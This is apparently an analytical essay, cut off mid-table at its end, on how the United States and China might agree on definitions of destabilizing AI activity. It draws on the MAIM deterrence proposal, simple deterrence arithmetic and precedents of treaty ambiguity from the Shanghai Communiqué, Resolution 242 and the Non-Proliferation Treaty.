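# Negotiating shared definitions of destabilizing AI activity between rival states

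## Why rivals would need a common definition, and where US–China talks stand

AI development is destabilizing when a rival state sees it as a threat to its survival or to the balance of power. A shared definition would be an agreement between rival states about which AI projects each considers dangerous enough to respond to. In practice the rivals are the United States and China, which lead the field. Most of the relevant experience comes from nuclear arms control, where American and Soviet negotiators had to agree on what counted as a launcher or a heavy bomber before they could limit either. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2024, but they have not publicly defined any kind of AI project or accident that both would treat as serious.

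The most recent meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, an hour-long talk in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, did not produce a shared definition. Trump told NBC afterward that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition" of what the minimum would be. These quotations deserve some caution because they come from an aggregator's account of the broadcast, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave a similar account to Fox News the same day, saying that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable ones, according to a Reuters report relayed by News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

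### Deterrence, red lines and the MAIM proposal

Deterrence means stopping an adversary from doing something by threatening a response that would hurt it more than the act would help it. A red line is a limit that a state says or implies it will punish a rival for crossing. In nuclear deterrence, the familiar example, each of two nuclear powers refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in return. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

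In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied this reasoning to AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. By superintelligence they mean AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state races to build superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state may gain a lead that no rival can counter. If it loses control, the rival is in danger along with everyone else. A rival that foresees either outcome has a strong reason to stop the project first. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that it also has the means, because such projects depend on large, vulnerable data centers. The means they describe escalate from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes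 on the data centers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the standoff stable, it proposes that states make their ladder of escalation clear, build data centers far from cities and allow each other some view inside. Critics doubt that the threats are credible or that sabotage would work for long. Even if the critics are wrong, the proposal has the demanding precondition that both sides can recognize a destabilizing project and agree on which projects qualify.

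In nuclear deterrence, an attack is fairly easy to recognize because sensors detect a missile launch within minutes and launching a hundred missiles has no commercial purpose. A bid for AI dominance is harder to recognize. It runs for months inside buildings that may also serve paying customers, and for much of that time it can look like work on a better commercial product. Nuclear retaliation also comes after the attack, when there is no doubt about what happened, whereas sabotage is only useful before the AI project succeeds, so the rival has to classify unfinished work.

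A little arithmetic shows where the definition enters. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain from a project if nobody interferes, *L* what it expects to lose if a rival sabotages the project, and *p* the probability that it assigns to sabotage. The state goes ahead when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, that is, when *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

With an illustrative gain of 10 and loss of 50, the cut-off is one in six. If the rival is certain to act against every project of a given type, but the builder sees only a one in ten chance that its own project belongs to that type, the builder puts *p* at 0.1, below the cut-off, and goes ahead. The rival then sabotages the project. Deterrence fails, despite a credible threat and sufficient means, because the two governments classify the project differently.

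A state can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If it cannot tell which of its rival's projects are destabilizing, it may attack one that its owners regard as ordinary business. The owners would see an unprovoked attack rather than the enforcement of a red line, and the two states would then argue over what "destabilizing" means.

### The terms that need defining

Almost any attempt to draw such a line involves a few technical terms. Training is the process of producing an AI model, in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of a trained model, whether to answer a question or to carry out a long task. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to produce a model, though there is dispute over what to include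 in that total.

"Frontier model" has two meanings that people often confuse. It can mean a model among the most capable of its time, a category that changes whenever a laboratory releases something better, or a model above a legal threshold, which stays fixed until the law is amended. Automated AI research means AI systems improving AI with reduced or no human direction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat it as a central concern because a project that speeds up its own progress could turn a narrow lead into a decisive one before a rival can respond.

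None of these terms refers to danger itself. Training compute is a measurable proxy for a danger that nobody can measure directly. A government fears what a model might do for its rival's armed forces, or do on its own. The less closely the proxy tracks those dangers, the less an agreement based on it is worth, even if both sides comply fully.

### Warning, counting and proof

States can want a definition for quite different purposes, and distinguishing these purposes helps when judging what the United States and China have agreed so far.

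One purpose is to warn a rival what will provoke a response. A government might announce that it would regard any attempt to automate AI research without human direction as a threat. That statement includes no numbers or procedures, but it could still change a rival's behavior if the rival understood it as intended. A warning doesn't require the rival's consent, but its meaning must survive translation, and the rival must connect the words with its own projects, the step that fails in the arithmetic above.

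If two states want to limit a quantity, they need something more: a counting rule, which is an agreed convention for assigning a number or category to an object based on features the other side can observe. For example, satellites could not verify a hypothetical ban on training runs above a certain number of FLOP, because they can see a building, its cooling equipment and its power lines but not the operations inside its chips. The parties would have to either open their data centers to some kind of inspection or count something cruder, such as sites above a certain electrical capacity, and accept that a large site might be doing nothing alarming.

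Proof is harder still, because one government has to show the other, or its own allies and legislature, that a breach took place. Under our hypothetical ban, the two governments would need to settle whether a laboratory that paused a run and resumed it a month later had carried out one run or two, and whose records should decide the matter. A definition good enough for a warning can be useless for proving a breach. For example, "human control" of AI, the phrase both governments like best, conveys a real concern, but it includes nothing a rival could count, and the presence of a responsible human in a chain of decisions leaves no trace that an outsider could check.

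### The official record, 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, as Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed to do the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology sector, and the meeting ended without a joint statement. On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

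The Lima statement is still the most specific agreement the two countries have reached about AI, because it covers only one decision about one class of weapon, and both sides know what a nuclear weapon is. It is clear enough as a warning, but it gives no test for human control, so neither side could use it to prove a breach. It also covers none of the civilian projects that MAIM is about.

Talks picked up again under Trump. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI-related risks among the agreements from the leaders' meetings in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The May agreement on AI was probably little more than an agreement to talk, and economic officials conducted much of the dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that an exchange on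 AI took place during the trade consultations just before the September summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused in those meetings on creating a channel for incidents.

On the day of his September talks with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is," according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). At the summit, the two governments nonetheless set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists AI seventh among eight points of consensus. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.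 Beijing then called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported.

In New York on November 10, Bessent promised an exchange of testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, with the aim of avoiding misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods could help the two countries agree on definitions, since laboratories that test for the same abilities in the same way will tend to develop a common idea of what counts as a dangerous result. Nothing public indicates which tests he had in mind.

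The Shenzhen meeting that followed was friendly but had little substance. Three days earlier, Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and before the meeting Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

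AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements. If they did, the agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to warfare in general. But Bessent described three different commitments, speaking first of "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of "major military actions," and finally of a rule that no major operation should begin without a human. The broadest would cover a drone choosing its route, while the narrowest would permit a great deal of autonomous killing once a commander had ordered the operation to start.

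The Chinese account does not settle which version is right, because it omits the military agreement. In the official English text, the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to prevent the security risks of AI and keep it always under human control. The text does not mention weapons, guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. Bessent may be reporting accurately what the two men said to each other, but the public has only one side's recollection of it, and a rival could not be held to that.

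In the same text, the two sides agreed to write an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability," a phrase from the vocabulary of deterrence. Arms control specialists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would gain by striking first, and "destabilizing" to mean the opposite. The Chinese readout applies the phrase to the whole relationship, from Taiwan to telecom fraud, and the word "stability" does not appear in the title of the White House's September fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The phrase therefore gives negotiators no agreed idea of what AI might destabilize. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

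### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

The September summit also produced a small dispute over what to call the technology, although neither government has treated it as a dispute. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence," or SI, which he had presented at the United Nations General Assembly shortly before Xi arrived. After the summit, the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributed the claim to the White House, while Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported the agreement as fact.

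Chinese texts from the same days are evidence against it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official English versions. The Americans announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents." The State Council, China's cabinet, announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents." The sentences otherwise match almost word for word, except that the American version has "by November" and the Chinese version has "in November." It looks very much as if officials negotiated a common text and each government then inserted its own term. Xinhua's Chinese list of results uses 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, throughout. So does Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), a report on the presidents' talks of September 24, even when paraphrasing Trump.

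By November, Chinese usage had shifted slightly. Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), uses 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") for Xi's words but translates Trump's "super intelligence" literally, as 超级智能. The English readout makes the same distinction. So Chinese officials will now quote the American term without adopting it themselves.

This would matter in an agreement, though it hardly matters in conversation between presidents, since everyone in the room knows what the subject is. Specialists already use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability, as *Superintelligence Strategy* does, while the White House uses it to mean all AI, including spam filters. A clause that restricted "SI" could therefore forbid nearly everything or, for now, possibly nothing, and each party could cite published sources to defend its reading. Experts outside government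 have begun compiling bilingual glossaries to prevent such confusion, but the summits show that a leader's speech can quickly undo that work.

### An incident channel without a public threshold

The same looseness affects the one channel that the two governments have agreed to build. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other. This was still largely the case on November 17, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private, but the laboratories whose models would cause the incidents cannot learn the rule from any public document.

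Officials could disagree about which incidents are "serious", the word Bessent has used. A model under test might break into a foreign company's network, a trading system might set off a fall in share prices in both countries, or a laboratory might discover that thieves had copied its best model. One government might call all three serious while the other recognized only the first. The American name for the channel adds further doubt, because a Chinese official who took "SI incident" in the specialist sense could reasonably conclude that none of them qualified.

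Any incident channel can also do only so much for deterrence. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings of serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover accidents, but the projects that worry Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are dangerous to a rival precisely when they succeed, and a training run that goes to plan is not an incident in any ordinary sense. Even a perfectly drafted threshold for reporting incidents would leave the question of destabilizing projects unresolved.

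Still, rivals can set up a channel before they agree on definitions. Some commentators have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 for use "in time of emergency" without listing what counted as an emergency. Eight years later, in 1971, they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war that specified some of the events each side had to report to the other immediately. These included accidental or unauthorized incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war, and unidentified objects detected by a side's missile warning systems.

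## Deciding how precise a definition should be

The hotline agreement did not define "emergency", while the 1971 agreement was more specific. Negotiators on AI face the same choice. They could ban any training run above a stated number of FLOP, or have both governments promise not to seek a "destabilizing advantage" without defining the term. Diplomats call the second approach constructive ambiguity when they keep the wording vague so that parties who disagree can both accept it.

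### The case for precision

Thomas Schelling, an economist whose books shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, argued that enemies can respect a limit without trusting each other if it stands out to both of them. Such a limit is a focal point, an option people settle on because each expects the other to. One of his examples was poison gas, which the European powers did not use against each other's armies in the Second World War. In a passage from his book *Arms and Influence* that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling considers other possible limits, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only by the defending side. Some might have made more sense than "no gas", but unlike that rule, they would all have raised questions about how much gas, where and in what circumstances.

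This argument favors simplicity more than exactness. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is exact, but it is no more obvious a choice than a limit twice as high, and a state that has seen its rival pass the first limit has no particular reason to expect the rival to stop at the second. An agreement can partly make up for this, because a number stands out once both governments have agreed to it.

A precise definition also lets a laboratory check its plans against a numerical limit before it starts a training run, so a state that wants to comply can avoid exceeding the limit by accident. If a state exceeds it anyway, its rival has a specific violation to prove.

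The drawback is that a precise line also shows a rival how far it can safely go. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as contests in which one state tries to take as much as it can without crossing the other's red line, often by a fait accompli, a gain made before the opponent can prevent it. *Advancing without Attacking* (Altman, 2018) develops the idea, using the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 as its main case. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western half of the city without attacking the troops there, and the Western powers flew in supplies instead of forcing their way through by road.

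### The case for vagueness

A vague line doesn't show a rival where it can safely stop. According to Asia Times, foreign governments have to weigh the risk of crossing Chinese red lines they cannot see, while Beijing can adjust its position without appearing inconsistent. The article adds that the tactic works because China enforces its lines, though selectively.

Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries' core territories or a stretch of unclear border. In his account, the lack of clarity made it easier to take land without starting a war. Although the figure does not show how many gray areas states left alone, and a training run takes far longer than occupying an island, the pattern is a reason not to expect vagueness alone to restrain a rival. A rival may be cautious in a gray area because it fears a response anywhere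 inside it, or bold because it thinks its opponent will use the lack of clarity as an excuse to do nothing.

Vagueness also makes it easier to reach agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, never defines "nuclear weapon." But some evidence from climate policy suggests that vague wording doesn't lead governments to promise more. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* analyzes all the pledges under the Paris Agreement and finds the ambiguous ones less ambitious than the precise ones. It attributes this to governments promising less when they are unsure what they can deliver, for fear of being seen to fall short. Governments negotiating an AI agreement could be similarly cautious, since neither knows what its laboratories will be able to build in two years.

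Perhaps the best argument for loose wording is that technology changes. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, tested this argument with 450 law students and lawyers, who competed for prizes worth about $25,000 by writing legal advice on an imaginary treaty. The treaty limited each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and participants had to decide whether a new satellite counted. Some read a specific definition that referred to a "planetary barycenter," and others read a broader one that referred to a "gravitational centerpoint." The new satellite was either much like earlier ones or followed an unusual path that never exactly repeats. Participants given the specific definition restricted the familiar satellite but tended not to restrict the novel one, while those given the broader definition tended to restrict both. With the broader definition, advising the government that had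 built the satellite made no statistically significant difference to participants' conclusions.

Canfil attributes the result to generality, which he separates from vagueness. "Vehicle" is a general word because it covers carts, cars and machines nobody has invented yet, and readers mostly agree on what belongs. "Large vehicle" is vague because readers will disagree about where large begins. He argues that general wording increases agreement among readers and vague wording reduces it. His experiment supports the first claim better than the second, since the broader version mixed two general provisions with two vague ones and nobody read a purely vague text. The lawyers in the experiment also had no classified programs to protect. The distinction is still useful for AI, where "any computation used to improve an AI model" is general and "excessive computation" is vague.

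Canfil's main historical example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which condemns the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices." The United States had not ratified the Protocol when its forces used a potent new tear gas in Vietnam in 1965, but even its allies complained. A government review in 1969 concluded that opinion probably favored reading the Protocol to cover tear gas, and President Gerald Ford later renounced most uses of it in war. The two sides still did not fully agree, because Ford presented his decision as national policy rather than a legal duty and kept exceptions for defensive uses that save lives.

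### A worked example

A simple model shows when a vague line restrains a rival better than a precise one. Suppose we can score AI capability from 0 to 100. A rival gains *x* from reaching capability *x* and loses *L* if the deterring state strikes.

Suppose first that the line is at 80, everyone knows it, and a response to crossing it is certain. A rival that stops just below the line gets almost 80. If it crosses, it does best by going to 100, which leaves it with 100 − *L*. That is 70 if *L* is 30 and 40 if *L* is 60, so in both cases the rival stops just below 80.

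Now suppose the rival knows only that the line lies somewhere between 60 and 100, with each point equally likely. The average position is still 80. At capability *x*, the chance that the rival has crossed the line is (*x* − 60)/40, so above 60 its expected payoff is

*x* − *L*(*x* − 60)/40.

Each further point of capability adds 1 to the rival's gain and *L*/40 to its expected loss. If *L* is more than 40, the rival does best to stop at 60. If *L* is less than 40, it does best to go to 100, where a strike is certain.

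| Loss from a strike | Known line at 80 | Line somewhere from 60 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 30 | Stops just below 80 | Goes to 100 (payoff 70, against 60 for stopping at 60) |
| *L* = 60 | Stops just below 80 | Stops at 60 (payoff 60, against 40 for going to 100) |

So a vague line holds back a rival with much to lose 20 points earlier than the precise line does. But a rival with less to lose reaches full capability despite the vague line, and the deterring state also has to strike. A government choosing between a vague and a precise line would need a good estimate of how much a strike would hurt its rival.

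The result assumes that the rival keeps its gain after the strike, which may not be true of sabotage. If a strike wipes out the gain and also inflicts *L*, even the rival with *L* = 30 stops at 60 under the vague line. The case for vagueness is therefore stronger if sabotage can destroy an AI project, and weaker if the project soon recovers, as critics of MAIM expect.

Doubt about whether the deterring state will respond favors a precise line over a vague one. Let *r* be the chance that it responds once the rival has crossed its line. With the original assumption about gains, the precise line holds as long as *r* × *L* is more than 20, but the vague line holds the rival at 60 only if *r* × *L* is more than 40. For a rival with *L* = 60, the chance of response must be above one in three for the precise line and above two in three for the vague one. Such doubt is common. In *The Art of Commitment*,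 a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling discusses threats that are hard to make believable because carrying them out would commit a country to something it might prefer not to do. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, written as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, warned that an adversary can simply ignore a red line. A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centers would be an extreme case of a hard-to-believe threat.

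The model's most serious omission is accidental crossings. The rival in the model knows exactly how capable its system will be and what range the line lies in, while a real laboratory knows neither. If a laboratory can predict capability to within 5 points, it can stay below a published line at 80 by aiming for 75, but it cannot work out a safety margin for an unpublished line. If it guesses that the line is at 80 but the other government would strike at 70, it comes under attack at 75 without having meant to cross the line. The risk of war is therefore much greater than one would estimate from *L* alone.

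A government that refuses to state its limit may be concealing it, or may not have decided on one. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) points out that leaders sometimes discover their own preferences only when they act.

### "Acknowledges" in the Shanghai Communiqué

The best-known example of constructive ambiguity between the United States and China concerns Taiwan. When President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972, Washington still recognized the government on Taiwan as the government of China, while Beijing considered Taiwan part of its territory. Neither side could adopt the other's view, but both wanted a joint statement.

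Part of their solution was to have each side state its own position on Taiwan. The negotiators chose the American wording carefully. In a draft in the American diplomatic record, *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*, Nixon acknowledged the Chinese belief in one China, and his government "takes note of that position." In the final text, reproduced in the Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013), the United States acknowledges that both Chinese sides consider Taiwan part of one China, and its government "does not challenge that position." The change gave Beijing a little more, since a government can take note of a claim and then dispute it. But the United States was still reporting what Chinese people believed, without stating whether it agreed.

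The Chinese version of the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué translated "acknowledges" as 认识到 (*renshi dao*), which expresses awareness or understanding, according to the encyclopedia article *Shanghai Communiqué*. When the United States and China established diplomatic relations on January 1, 1979, the English text of their second communiqué again said that the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" on Taiwan, but the Chinese text used 承认 (*cheng ren*), the ordinary word for formally recognizing a government. Clark's *China-US recognition* cites an American account that the United States had insisted on "acknowledge" to avoid "recognize," and reports that the American side later said it had missed the nuance in the translation. Washington has relied on the English text ever since.

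The wording allowed the two countries to begin a working relationship, and both still cite it more than fifty years later. It worked largely because it did not require either government to take any specific action immediately. Under an agreement to limit AI projects, by contrast, laboratories would have to decide at once which projects it covered. The 1979 translation also shows that one side can gain an advantage, or appear to, when a single verb changes and the other side's negotiators overlook it.

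### "Territories" in Resolution 242

Resolution 242 was ambiguous because English allowed the drafters to omit a definite article. In the war of June 1967, Israel captured the West Bank, East Jerusalem, the Gaza Strip, the Sinai Peninsula and the Golan Heights. The Security Council spent much of that November on competing drafts, and on November 22 it voted unanimously for a British one (UN Security Council, *Resolution 242 (1967)*, 1967).

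The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242 calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict," without specifying which territories or how many. The French text has "des territoires occupés," and Naharnet's *The Tricky UN Resolution on Middle East Peace* explains that "des" here means "from the," which suggests all of them. English and French were then the Council's two working languages, so the French text was more than a courtesy translation. Israel has relied on the English text to argue that the resolution does not oblige it to give up everything it captured, while those who expect a full withdrawal can point to the French.

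The English text was deliberately vague. The British government later told Parliament that the omission of "all" before "territories" was intentional, and that the demand for withdrawal belonged with the demand for secure and recognized boundaries. Some diplomats objected at the time. In the record of the meeting, the United Nations' *Mideast situation*, one speaker complained that the lack of a time limit or any procedure almost nullified the reference to withdrawal.

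A divided Security Council adopted Resolution 242 unanimously, and negotiators have used it as a starting point ever since. But unlike the sentence on Taiwan, it called for a physical act, Israeli withdrawal from occupied territory, and the parties disagreed about how much withdrawal it required as soon as anyone tried to carry it out. A clause requiring states to suspend "destabilizing training runs" would raise the same problem. An American official could read it as covering a few extreme runs and a Chinese official as covering all the largest ones, or the other way around.

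### When ambiguity becomes destructive

YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* argues that ambiguity can do good when both sides consent to it. Consent is probably necessary, but a water agreement between Israel and Jordan suggests that it is not enough. In their 1994 peace treaty, the two countries agreed to cooperate in finding an extra 50 million cubic meters of drinkable water a year for Jordan, without settling where it would come from or who would pay. The treaty also had no rule for sharing a shortage. When a severe drought came in 1999, Israel proposed cutting its deliveries and Jordan protested.

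In *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, Fischhendler (2008) used this agreement to study the effects of vague wording after a treaty is signed. He accepts that ambiguity helps negotiators finish a treaty, but he focuses on the later period, when officials have to manage a shared resource under it. He noted that nobody had yet examined empirically whether constructive ambiguity could turn destructive at that stage. The drought suggests one way it can, because vague wording had postponed a dispute until a year when water was scarce and both governments had less room to compromise. An AI agreement could have the same problem if the first dispute over its meaning arose during a breakthrough that one side feared.

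Ambiguity about consequences is at least as dangerous as ambiguity about duties. In November 2002, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions and demanded full cooperation with weapons inspectors. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) treats the resolution's ambiguity as intentional. The resolution left unclear who would decide that Iraq had missed its last chance to comply, and whether member states could then use force without another vote. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, arguing that they already had the authority to do so. Other members disagreed. A MAIM agreement with a vague consequence clause would leave the same questions open between two nuclear powers, and either might decide on its own that the other had breached it.

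### Intermediate forms

Negotiators can also combine the two kinds of wording, for instance by stating a general principle and adding precise examples. Two governments might agree not to build AI systems that could disable each other's nuclear forces, including any model trained to locate missile submarines. The example would settle the clearest case, and the principle would cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. The drafters would need to state that the list is incomplete, or a lawyer could argue that whatever it omits is allowed.

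The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines the two in this way. Its definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not the treaty lists it by name. The lists mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. Canfil treats the treaty as a failure of precision. He argues that the nerve agent novichok, which attackers used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, escaped the treaty because it was not listed. The omission left a real gap in monitoring, which members took until 2020 to close, but it did not make the weapon legal.

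The principle still needs words that a rival cannot easily redefine. In September 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned, without specifying how he would respond, that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union gave Cuba ground-to-ground missiles or other significant offensive capability. A week later, the Soviet government described its weapons in Cuba as purely defensive, although nuclear missiles were already on their way. It could make that claim because "offensive" depended on the owner's purpose, and "destabilizing" has the same weakness.

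Another compromise is a precise public floor with a vague reserve. A state announces a level above which it will certainly respond, and warns that it may also respond to some projects below it. In the model, the line for a certain strike would stay at 80, and the risk below it would rise from zero at 60 to a maximum just before 80. Under the original assumption about gains, this is of limited help. If the maximum risk is below one in three, both rivals still advance almost to 80. If it is above one in three, the rival with *L* = 60 stops at 60, but the rival with *L* = 30 no longer finds it worthwhile to stop below the line and goes to 100. The reserve works much better if a strike destroys the gain, because a maximum risk of one in four is then enough to hold both rivals at 60. With the floor, laboratories would at least know which projects were certain to draw a response.

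Governments can also publish a general commitment and put the numbers in a private annex. This would let them agree on sensitive details, such as how much computing power each side can detect from outside a data center, without revealing them to other countries. They could also change a threshold without a public quarrel. But each government would have to tell its own companies that train AI what the limits are, and every briefing would increase the chance of a leak. The annex would also need English and Chinese versions, and because few people could see it, a mistranslation like the one in 1979 could go unnoticed for longer.

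## Leaving the central term undefined in nuclear treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) doesn't define "nuclear weapon," yet almost every country has joined it since it opened for signature in 1968. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices." The treaty doesn't define "manufacture" either. The American and Soviet diplomats who drafted most of the text negotiated Articles I and II for about two years, so they had time to define these terms if they had wanted to.

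Article IX of the treaty defines nuclear-weapon states exactly, as those that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Earlier drafts used terms that were harder to apply. Shaker (1980), an Egyptian delegate to the talks, recounts in his history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* that the American drafts referred first to states with "independent power to use" nuclear weapons and then to states "controlling" them, while the Soviet draft referred to states "possessing" them. Britain objected that a country could put off ratifying until it possessed a bomb, and that a country merely guarding an ally's weapons might already qualify. Whether a country had already exploded a device was much harder to dispute, because other countries can usually detect an explosion.

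### An understanding the drafters kept out of the text

In March 1966, the American delegation put "nuclear weapons" in its draft list of definitions, followed by a blank. It said it was convinced a definition was needed but that technical experts could write one later, and nobody ever filled in the blank.

A conversation in Washington the following January suggests one reason. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation between ACDA Director William C. Foster* (1967), the West German ambassador, Heinrich Knappstein, asked why the draft did not say "warhead." A broad reading of "nuclear weapon" might have outlawed the West German aircraft and missiles that could carry American warheads. The State Department's legal adviser, Leonard Meeker, replied that the term had never included the delivery vehicle. Foster, who ran the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency,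 told Knappstein the Soviets understood that whatever the treaty did not prohibit was permitted.

Moscow had long opposed NATO's nuclear arrangements with West Germany. Shaker tends to agree with Mason Willrich, a former lawyer at Foster's agency, that a written definition excluding delivery vehicles might have drawn attention to how much the Soviet Union had conceded. Because the treaty left the term undefined, Soviet diplomats could accept the arrangements without publicly approving them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave the American interpretation to the Senate in 1968, and the Soviets, who had seen it in advance, did not object.

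This ambiguity was safer than that of the missing article in Resolution 242, because the two drafters of the NPT agreed on what the words meant and chose not to write it down. Delegates outside their private talks had more trouble understanding the term, and Shaker found confusion about it at the United Nations as late as May 1968.

### The definition in the Treaty of Tlatelolco

Latin American governments did define "nuclear weapon" in the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*, which they signed in Tlatelolco, Mexico City, in 1967. Article 5 covers any device "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" that also has characteristics suited to warlike use. It excludes a missile or other carrier that can be separated from the device.

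Shaker thinks the drafters adapted Article 5 from the US Atomic Energy Act, with one important change. The Act classifies a device by whether its "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one, whereas Article 5 classifies it by its characteristics. Inspectors could in principle examine those without guessing what the owner intended.

The definition still did not prevent a dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions. Article 18 of the treaty allows them, even with devices similar to those in weapons, as long as they are consistent with the rest of the treaty. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Brazil read Article 18 as permission to build and explode its own devices. Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat who was the treaty's main architect, replied that a state would first have to show that the explosion did not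 require a nuclear weapon as defined in Article 5. Experts agreed that this was impossible with the technology of the time, so on his reading nobody could use the permission yet. Both governments could cite the text, and although the treaty defined a weapon by its characteristics, they were again arguing about what a device was for.

The NPT avoids that question with the words "or other nuclear explosive devices," which the United States and the Soviet Union added in their identical drafts of August 1967. Foster had explained the reasoning that January, when Ambassador Knappstein asked whether West Germany and France could jointly develop a device to dig a canal between the Moselle and the Rhine. Any device able to do that could also serve as a weapon, so the treaty prohibits peaceful devices as well as weapons, and nobody has to judge the owner's intentions. In return, Article V promises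 other countries the benefits of any peaceful explosions that the nuclear powers develop.

India and Brazil objected to the broader wording, and neither signed. India's delegate pointed out that Switzerland made no cars but would hardly sign away the right to make them. Brazil compared the ban to asking peaceful countries to give up industrial explosives.

### "Manufacture" and the Foster criteria

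"Manufacture" was harder to leave to common understanding, because building a bomb takes years and most of the early steps also serve civilian purposes. The Soviet draft of 1965 would have banned countries from preparing to manufacture nuclear weapons. In February 1966, the Swedish delegate Alva Myrdal compared the process to a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block. She argued that banning only the final act would come too late, but that policing the early thoughts of politicians and scientists would be difficult and intrusive, so she wanted to block a rung somewhere in the middle. The final text drops the Soviet phrase about preparation and doesn't specify a rung.

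Foster came closest to identifying one in 1968, in a written answer for the Senate hearings on the treaty. He thought it impossible to define "manufacture" comprehensively at that time, so he gave examples instead:

| Activity | Foster's view |
|---|---|
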